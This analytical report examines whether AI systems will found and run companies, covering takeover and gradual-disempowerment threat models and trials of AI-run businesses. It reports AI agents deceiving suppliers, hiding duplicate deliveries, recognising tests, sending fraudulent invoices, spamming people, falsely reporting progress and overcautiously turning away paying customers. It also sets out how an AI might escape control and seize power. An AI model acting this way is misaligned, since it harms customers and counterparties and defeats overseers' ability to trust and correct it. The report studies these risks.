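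Argentina's retreat is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because domestic critics were enough to make an unusually enthusiastic government add a responsible person. But European company law shows how strong the pull can be once one country offers easier terms. In 1992 a Danish couple who wanted to do business in Denmark registered their company, Centros, in Britain, because Britain required almost no starting capital and Denmark required a lot. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Denmark couldn't refuse to register the company's branch. Tens of thousands of businesses from other EU countries then registered in Britain, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that founders could start with €1.

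Denmark lost because European law obliged it to accept British companies. Countries without that obligation can refuse to let a foreign AI-run company sell to their citizens, open a bank account or rent computing power. Arbel and colleagues rely on that kind of pressure to stop companies from moving to the most lenient country. A small country that permits AI-run companies gains much less if those companies can trade only with each other.

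Stricter countries would face more pressure to allow AI-run companies if those companies did well elsewhere. Suppose the countries that permit them produce 20% of the world's output and grow five percentage points faster each year than the rest. By the growth model used earlier, they would produce half of it in about 28 years. The other countries would then be shutting themselves out of half the world's trade, and their own companies would be asking for the same freedom.

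## A research ban, or the end of companies

Byrnes takes only the two remaining reasons for answering "no" seriously: a permanent worldwide ban on AI research, and an AI takeover that leaves no use for companies. He mentions both in his essay but does not defend either.

### What a ban would have to cover

A ban would settle the question only if it applied everywhere, began early enough and never ended. It would also have to cover research, because once somebody publishes a way to build an AI founder, anyone with enough chips can use it.

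*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a worldwide halt might work. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The coalition would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any that uses more than 10²². Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members could demand inspections at short notice and, as a last resort, attack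 a site where somebody was developing superintelligence.

Counting chips works only while powerful AI needs a lot of them. Byrnes doubts that it always will, and in 2024 he imagined a hobbyist building a human-level AI on a gaming computer. Scher and colleagues share part of this worry. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third every year. MIRI reckons that one H100 is as powerful as 3 to 10 home computers, so 16 of them equal 48 to 160. At that rate, a single home computer could do the same job after

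log₃ 48 ≈ 3.5 years to log₃ 160 ≈ 4.6 years

They also concede that AI built on different principles would probably need much less computing, and that their agreement would fail if such AI worked. Byrnes expects AI of this kind.

They would therefore restrict research as well. The coalition would control or prohibit work on better AI chips, on training AI across scattered computers, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

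That estimate suits today's methods better than it would suit a new method. Byrnes points out that hardly anyone follows the work of researchers like George, and that this will probably remain true until a new approach starts to beat language models. He thinks an AI that people can't control could arrive a couple of years after that, or immediately. Inspectors would therefore have to recognise the important idea before most AI researchers did. States might also cheat. Byrnes gives the example of the Soviet Union, which ratified the 1970s treaty against biological weapons and secretly continued to develop them.

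### A ban that lasts, and starts in time

MIRI wants the ban to be temporary. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions, perhaps after decades, once researchers had a years-long record of making AI do what people intend and governments had strong controls on its misuse. A country could also leave with twelve months' notice, though the others could take steps to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. If the halt ended as Scher and colleagues hope, AI could start founding companies, so the halt would only have delayed the answer to this report's question.

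A ban intended to be permanent could still collapse. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. Even a very stable ban therefore gives weak support for "no".

Some politicians do want a permanent ban. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act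 before another warning shot. National laws could help to build support for a treaty, but they achieve little alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They admit that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist yet.

A ban on superintelligence could also come too late for Byrnes's purpose. The bicycle-light shop doesn't need a chief executive who is smarter than people at everything. The reader who thinks today's language models could already outperform a management hierarchy cites AI forecasters that match the best people at predicting events. If that reader is right, a ban that let everyone keep using existing models would still let AI take over many companies. But the reader also thinks a very good human chief executive with AI managers would probably stay better than AI managers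 alone for a long time, so a ban might keep humans in charge of the best companies.

MIRI's proposal has a similar weakness. It mainly controls the training of new models, and MIRI warns that governments would need much more intrusive controls once somebody had trained an AI that could automate much of AI research. A ban on AI managers would need those controls too, because the AI would already exist and inspectors would have to check how people used it.

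### If AI takes power

Byrnes expects an AI takeover partly because people would pay for AI that can found companies. Such an AI has to plan ahead, experiment and persist after failures, so he expects developers to build AI that pursues goals. He thinks nobody knows how to choose those goals precisely, and that many goals would give an AI a reason to seek power. For example, an AI driven by curiosity might try to escape people's control if it expected them to stop giving it interesting work. Its owners might run it anyway because it made money, just as slave owners profited from people who were waiting for a chance to revolt.

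The AI wouldn't need to be able to defeat everyone at the start. Byrnes compares it to Stalin, who couldn't have beaten the rest of Russia in a fight but gained power by winning allies. He guesses that the chips that exist when such software arrives could run tens to hundreds of millions of AIs, and that factories would quickly switch to making robots for them. Once AIs could run the mines, power stations and chip factories, they would no longer depend on people.

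People who expect humans to stay in control dispute the first steps. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta with George, compares intelligence to a map, which can show a route but has no goals of its own. On this view, AI will have dangerous goals only if somebody gives it some. Byrnes replies that developers will have to give AI goals to make it useful, and that an AI with almost any goal can have a reason to avoid being switched off. George expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to notice problems and fix them. Byrnes doubts that people would have enough time or use it well.

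The argument gives a reason to worry about AI with badly chosen goals, but it doesn't show that developers will fail. Most researchers are also less pessimistic than Byrnes, who considers a takeover the most likely future. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably thought the chance was smaller. AI has advanced a lot since then, so opinions may have changed.

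A company lets people who don't fully trust one another pool their money, divide the profits and settle disputes in court. AIs that had seized power might have no shareholders to pay and no courts to obey, and copies with the same goal could share what they had. AIs with conflicting goals would still need some way to trade, and their arrangements might look a lot like companies. So Byrnes's "no" requires both that AIs take over and that they then organise themselves without companies.

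The takeover might also come after a period in which AIs founded companies in huge numbers. Suppose people start one million companies a year for 20 years, AIs then start 99 million in a single year, and then companies disappear. AIs would have founded about 83% of all the companies started in those 21 years.

### Companies that outlast human control

People could also lose power while companies carry on. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software that advises managers becomes so good that the managers let it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and power begin to trade mainly with one another, until as a group they need nothing from outside. They replace their remaining workers and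 give them generous retirement packages.

Nobody stops the companies because at first almost everyone benefits. Goods become very cheap, so harm is hard to prove in court. In one version, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. By the time it is understood that the companies are not working for people, shutting them down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

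Critch also tells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. He thinks the competitive pressure to produce matters more than which person or machine takes each step, so fixing or shutting down one company would not be enough.

A commenter asked why a company would end up like this if its AI served its shareholders. Such an AI would warn the board, and if oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as it did to build factories. Critch replied that boards would tell the AI to stop consulting them because their rivals had already done so. Each board would prefer everyone to slow down, but none could arrange it. Critch's reply explains how oversight could disappear, but not why AIs that still cared about their owners would let them suffocate. For the story to end that way, the AIs' goals would have to drift far from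 what the owners want.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for the economy, culture and government. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence without rebelling.

Workers lose their importance first. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century. AI can work around the clock, and employers don't pay payroll taxes or a minimum wage for it. As people come to expect automation, they have less reason to spend years learning a job, which makes companies rely on AI even more. Workers lose the leverage they once had from being able to strike.

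People who lose their wages then matter less as customers. Household spending is about 70% of the American economy. Suppose an economy produces £100 and households spend £70 of it. If output rises to £10,000 and household spending to £700, people are ten times richer, but 93% of demand comes from elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

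Voters could lose influence for a related reason. Governments that depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials have to keep them reasonably satisfied. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and uses AI for policing depends on its citizens much less. Some oil-rich states are already in this position. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they will depend on a government that needs their taxes and labor less than before.

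Companies could change over gradually or be replaced suddenly. In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and AI can reduce their human share gradually, but if every firm is either all-human or all-machine, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human firms. For example, if a human-only factory makes a bicycle light for £20.00 and a machine-only rival's cost falls from £20.10 to £19.90, the human factory may lose its whole market. Sudden replacement is more likely to lead to AIs founding companies as well as running them, because new firms replace the old ones.

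### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios treat people as far too passive. He complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. The Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries would also respond in different ways, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

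This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. But resistance only prevents disempowerment if it succeeds, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI profits and passing laws that require human oversight and limit what AI may own. They expect such measures to delay the problem rather than solve it, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that hold back may fall behind.

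Arbel and colleagues, who want AIs to run companies under a special legal form, answer that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. This works only if governments keep listening to voters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so oil income doesn't automatically end democracy. But Norway still needs its workers, and a fully automated country wouldn't need any.

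People can hand decisions to AI without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. If the founder of the light shop and the aunt can still replace the AI that runs it, they have only delegated the work. But their ownership gives them little control if every possible replacement would behave the same way and closing the shop would leave them with no income.

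In a world of gradual disempowerment, the answer to Byrnes's question is "yes", because AIs found and run companies that still own property, sign contracts and compete. The answer is also "yes" in the production web, at least until nobody is left to enforce the contracts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. That share would also be a good measure of progress towards a "yes", though a high share wouldn't show whether people could still change course.

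## What AI systems have done when given a business to run

The number of decisions companies hand to AI will depend partly on how well AI makes them. Since 2025, researchers and startups have put AI in charge of simulated companies, vending machines, a shop, a café and several small online businesses. The best models now make money in some simulations, and one real vending machine became a modest success. Most of the other real businesses have lost money.

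### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that also puts AI in charge of real businesses. A model receives $500 and tries to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, orders by e-mail, moves stock from a storage room to the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that can't pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. Some suppliers overcharge or substitute other goods, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. One year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to remember or write down what it ordered months earlier.

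In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than the previous Claude Opus. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, or about four times Astra's average, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That estimate is not an average of real people's results. The scores leave out the cost of running the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) during the year. At $10 per million tokens, for example, that would cost $600 to $1,000.

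The models also cheated. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers and misled them about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. A real supplier could sue or stop delivering, so a model that behaved like this in a real business might earn less than its score suggests.

Competition lowers the scores. When GPT-6 Sol ran a machine at the same location as two other models, it won three of four games but averaged $10,530, 27% less than it earned alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which the models tried to fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

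A strong model can also do badly because it detects that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in the autumn, ranked only 12th on the benchmark. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recalled the paper about the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon does program suppliers to cheat and fail. Its low rank is weak evidence of how it would treat a supplier it took to be real.

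### Simulated companies

Running a vending machine involves few kinds of decisions. Skyfall AI, the startup that buys businesses for its AI to run, began with a theme park simulator called Mini Amusement Parks. According to Stanciuc, Skyfall found in late 2025 that people ran a park several times better than the leading language models at the time, which are now a year old.

In June 2026 a harder simulation, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), gave each of 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers to run for 500 days. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay from cancellations, sales records and social media posts. Many decisions take weeks to have an effect. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products and the economy goes up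 and down.

The models went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs, and only three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million, and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point, but its best run ended with $33,000.

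A simple program did better than all of the models. It used fixed prices, concentrated on a few groups of customers, adjusted capacity to recent use, and finished with $15.8 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best, while a real founder can't rerun the market to find out which prices would have worked. Still, the program shows that much better results were possible, and the researchers loosely estimate that a perfect player could reach $2.2 billion. No people played, so nobody knows how well a good human chief executive would have done.

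*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) made the models compete in a simulation where eight companies start with $500,000 each and sell to the same customers for 500 days. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A rule-based program lost $47,000, and the other five models lost more than that. Sol beat the rule-based program here but lost to one in *CEO-Bench*, which may be due to differences in the simulations or the rules rather than progress in AI since June.

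*CEO Arena* also measured how each model affected its competitors. The researchers ran the same market twice, once with the model running a company and once with the rule-based program running it. Sol's company did about $132,000 better than it did under the program, while the other seven did about $221,000 worse combined. Astra's company did $116,000 better, and its competitors' results also improved, by $350,000, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales.

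This matters for the economic argument that AI-run companies will multiply because they are profitable. A company can profit by taking customers from its competitors, but its owner would gain nothing by copying it if the copies only took customers from one another. In all three markets where AI ran every company, the eight companies together lost money.

Other tests cover the work of employees instead of managers. In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with 175 office tasks. The best model completed 24% of them at first and about 30% by the following year. Models have improved a lot since then, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them in November on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An AI chief executive that relied on AI staff would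 therefore still have to catch many of their mistakes.

### From a vending machine to a shop

Andon Labs has also tested AI agents in real businesses. In 2025 it installed a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and let Anthropic's model Claude run it. In the first weeks, Claude sold tungsten cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. It also reports that the agents often prioritized pleasing customers over making money, and that one sold credit on terms that amounted to a very bad loan for the business.

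In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had largely ended the vending machine's loss-making weeks. That same month, *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded the AI running a similar machine to give away its entire stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people couldn't do much better. His view is hard to reconcile with Andon's own estimate that a good human strategy would earn four times as much as the best model in the simulation, though selling snacks may be easier in an office with friendly customers.

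The *Fortune* journalists who tested a similar agent before a conference found a different weakness. The agent detected a forged letter from the hotel and refused to buy firearms or marijuana. But when about 25 people sent it requests at the same time, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. A chief executive usually has a hundred tasks at once, and Petersson said the agent becomes overwhelmed by that many, although it does a single task very well.

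In April 2026 Andon opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, on a three-year lease. It gave an AI called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, dealt with suppliers and hired two full-time workers. Andon formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Thirteen days after the opening, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club. It also said that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, which wouldn't be enough to sustain the shop through a three-year lease.

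Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon, in a neighbourhood with plenty of passers-by. The shop sold board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. To buy a root beer, the reporter had to order it by telephone from Luna, the AI running the shop, although a human clerk was standing at the counter. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Five months after opening, it had $60,000 left, which would last until the following spring at $8,000 a month.

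It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Petersson says Andon's businesses have no human decision-makers, but the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve whatever Luna decided. The clerk, Felix, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a coaster and asking him to remove it. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

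In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the shop's only purpose is to advertise Andon. If so, the $40,000 loss may be cheap publicity, and the shop's accounts are a poor guide to what an owner who needed a profit would have achieved.

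### The café without a stove

Andon also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An AI called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, had a budget of just over $21,000. People make and serve the coffee. An Andon employee who lives nearby handles the till and the technical side, though Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that the employee rarely comes by.

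Mona set up the café well. It arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised for baristas and interviewed them by phone. These tasks can take the founder of a small café months. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

The daily orders were much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's own account that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Too much bread arrived on some days,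 and on others Mona ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon, blamed the limited amount of text the model can hold in view. Once an old order drops out of that text, Mona forgets placing it. Mistakes like this are to be expected if, as Byrnes argues, language models don't really learn on the job. But requiring Mona to check a stock list before every purchase would have stopped it from buying the gloves and probably most of the napkins. The mistake with the eggs is harder to excuse, because Mona could have asked what equipment the kitchen had.

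By May, the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Much of the money had gone on setting up, so Andon hoped the accounts would improve. Six months later, the café still made no profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

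Those figures suggest that sales fell after the opening. Sales of $5,700 in the first few weeks average at least $200 a day, while ten purchases at $8 each would bring in $80. The novelty may have worn off, though a café with outdoor seating would also sell less in a Swedish November.

The cost of the AI matters more to a small business than to a large one. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in fees for 500 simulated days. That is a tiny expense for a company with $1 million, but every dollar matters to a café with ten customers a day. To take over small businesses as well as large ones, AI will have to become cheaper as well as better.

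### Businesses that the AI chose

Andon chose the kind of business for both the shop and the café. A test of whether AI can found a company would have to let the AI make that choice.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the startup gave the model an existing iPhone app, $350 and a computer, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had gone from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. The model improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Bottleneck put the total loss at $447, although the model's balance fell by only about $100.

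Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the startup gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. After Qwen 3.8 sent so many e-mails that its providers blocked them, it instead sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them unwanted e-mails. Meta's Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

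The models spent about $360 on purchases, while the computing cost about $2,800, or $400 per model for three days. At that rate, each model would cost nearly $49,000 a year, which is as much as many employees earn. Patel expects another copy of an AI manager to cost pennies, but for a business this small it still costs far more.

Andon Labs ran a more careful version, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the rules were stricter than Bottleneck's. Each business received $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. It couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers couldn't simply get from a chatbot. The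 businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

All 15 lost money. Together they sold $826 worth of goods and services in 12 sales and lost $2,742, before the cost of computing.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't accept websites' terms of service, and turned away paying customers because it applied the 24-hour rule too strictly. An owner who wanted a successful company would probably prefer Fable, which found people who needed something quickly. Its funeral programmes brought in $338 from two sales, and its energy reports for builders $316 from four. But the funeral business still lost $503, more than any other, because Fable spent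 so much on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

The funeral programmes are a sensible idea, since bereaved families can't wait a week for a printer. Fable found the opportunity, committed money to it and set up the business, which makes it a founder by this report's definition, even though Andon had provided the money and the accounts. In three days, it hadn't found a way to reach customers for less than they paid. Human founders often have the same problem, but they usually have more time to solve it.

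In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup, HurumoAI, and filled its posts, including that of chief executive, with AI agents, as he recounts in his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents reported progress on work that nobody had done. When he joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had bought for them. They did produce a prototype in about three months: Sloth Surf, a program that wastes time online on its user's behalf. But Ratliff found that the agents did nothing unless he started them, and then didn't stop when they should have.

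### Businesses bought for the AI

Skyfall AI bought businesses that already had customers, so it didn't have to find the first ones. It aims to double a business's revenue within six months. Of its three businesses, one has already increased its revenue by 127.7%, one still has slightly less revenue than when it was bought, and one is too new to judge.

The result is encouraging, but it is hard to judge without the starting amount. Growth of 127.7% could mean that a website went from $1,000 a month to $2,277, or from $100,000 to $227,700. Revenue can also rise because the owner spends more on advertising than the new customers bring in, as Fable did with its funeral programmes. Skyfall supplied the figures itself, and a person still approves the most important decisions.

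Stanciuc also describes a failure of organisation at one of the businesses, where two of Steve's agents kept passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. The two agents presumably had the same goal, but one lacked the access it needed to make the change. Patel expects copies of an AI to work together better than people do because they share the same goal.

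### How much independence the AIs had

The table compares the real businesses that AI started or took over in 2026. In every case, the organisation running the trial provided the money.

| Business | Who chose it | Money provided | Who approved decisions | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Andon chose a shop, the AI chose the goods | $100,000 | The AI by Andon's account, people by a visiting reporter's | Served customers, handled stock | $60,000 left after five months |
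| Stockholm café | Andon | Over $21,000 | Mostly the AI | Made and served coffee, looked after the till | $5,700 of early sales, no profit by November |
| Andon's 15 online businesses | The AIs | $1,000 each | The AIs | Some tasks that the AIs couldn't or wouldn't do | $826 of sales, $2,742 lost before computing |
| Bottleneck's seven models | The AIs | $300 each | The AIs | Cancelled the invoices afterwards | No sales, nearly $3,200 lost |
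| Bottleneck's iPhone app | Bottleneck | $350 | The AI | Built the app beforehand | No new revenue, $447 lost |
| Skyfall's three businesses | Skyfall | Up to $1 million planned for one purchase | The owner, for the most important | Set the direction | Monthly revenue up 127.7%, down 3%, and too new to judge |

The AIs that had the most freedom did worst, and the only business to report strong growth had an owner who approved the main decisions. But Skyfall's businesses had customers from the start and months to grow, whereas Andon's and Bottleneck's AIs had to find customers within a few days, so the owner's approval can't be assumed to explain the difference.

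### What a fair comparison would need

None of these real trials had a comparison group. Many human-run cafés lose money in their first seven months, and few new websites are profitable after 77 hours. Suppose one human founder in ten could make a profit under the rules of Andon's trial. Fifteen founders of that standard would all lose money with a probability of

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%

If few human founders could succeed at the same task, 15 failures out of 15 would be unsurprising even if the AIs were just as good as people. But if three founders in ten could succeed, equally good AIs would have only about a 0.5% chance of failing all 15 times, and the result would be strong evidence that the AIs are worse than people. Nobody has measured how often human founders would succeed.

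Publicity makes the comparison harder still. Newspapers around the world wrote about the Stockholm café, and an ordinary café of that size could not have bought that much attention. An AI-run business may therefore sell more in its first weeks than it would without the coverage. Publicity also attracts people who want to trick the AI, such as the journalists who emptied the vending machine, so the accounts could overstate or understate how well the AI runs the business.

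The owners can also rescue a business or keep it open for reasons of their own. Andon can pay the staff if sales collapse, or send an employee to repair the till. An ordinary owner might have closed the San Francisco shop by now, but Andon learns from every month it stays open. Survival is therefore a poor measure of success for these companies. Profit is a better one, but only if the accounts include the costs of computing, wages and the time the owner's staff spend helping.

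A convincing trial would randomly assign AI or human managers to similar shops. Customers wouldn't know which kind of manager a shop had, both kinds of shop would have the same budget, and nobody would rescue the ones that were failing. If half the human-run shops survived for two years and 70% of the AI-run ones did, researchers would need about 90 shops of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A startup with one shop and one café couldn't run a trial that large, but a company that owned several hundred small websites could do it cheaply.

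### When the gap might close

Lukas Petersson estimated in June that AI could already run vending machines entirely, and that it could do the same for a company like Walmart in two years and for health care in five. He expects AI to be smarter than people within two or three years, so he thinks the limits will be regulation and physical work. His company has more experience of this than almost any other, but it also sells software for running businesses with AI. Its own shop and café aren't yet profitable, and Walmart has thousands of shops.

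The simulated vending machine gives a slower estimate. The best score on *Vending-Bench 2* has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, Astra's $15,515 would reach the $63,000 of a strong human strategy after

(63,000 − 15,515) / 822 ≈ 58 months

which is the summer of 2031. The straight line has fitted past results well, but one new method could bring the date forward by years. Models that recognise the test could also make the score less informative.

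Broader forecasts of AI progress disagree by decades. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an update in which all its forecasters expected AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Those tasks would presumably include running a company. An AI that can replace top researchers might not be able to do that, because it could be excellent at designing experiments and still make basic business mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

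The Forecasting Research Institute used a different definition in its June 2026 report. It asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. An AI that outperformed nearly everyone in management, law and accounting but not in one other desk job would fail the Institute's test, but it could still meet the "virtually all tasks" definition, which allows a few exceptions. Running a company is only one of the occupations on the Institute's list, so AI could master it long before 2047. But an AI better than nine in ten managers would not necessarily match the best founders, such as Jeff Bezos, as Byrnes's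 argument from a tie assumes it would.

Neither forecast covers what the AI will cost. An AI that meets both definitions but costs $130 a day to run will still lose money in a café that takes in $80 a day.

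## When a human decision-maker is worth the cost

A company that pays people to check an AI's work has to get something in return. Byrnes expects human reviewers to slow AIs down and make their decisions worse, so companies with less review would take customers from companies with more. But he is thinking of AI that is better at business than any human. For weaker AI, whether reviewers are worth paying for depends on how often the AI is wrong, whether a reviewer can tell, and how much a mistake costs.

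### When review pays

On average, reviewing a decision is worthwhile if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *T* + *D* + *O*

Here *e* is the chance that the AI has made a bad decision, *c* is the share of bad decisions the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching one. *T* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *D* is the cost of the delay, and *O* is the average cost of good decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules.

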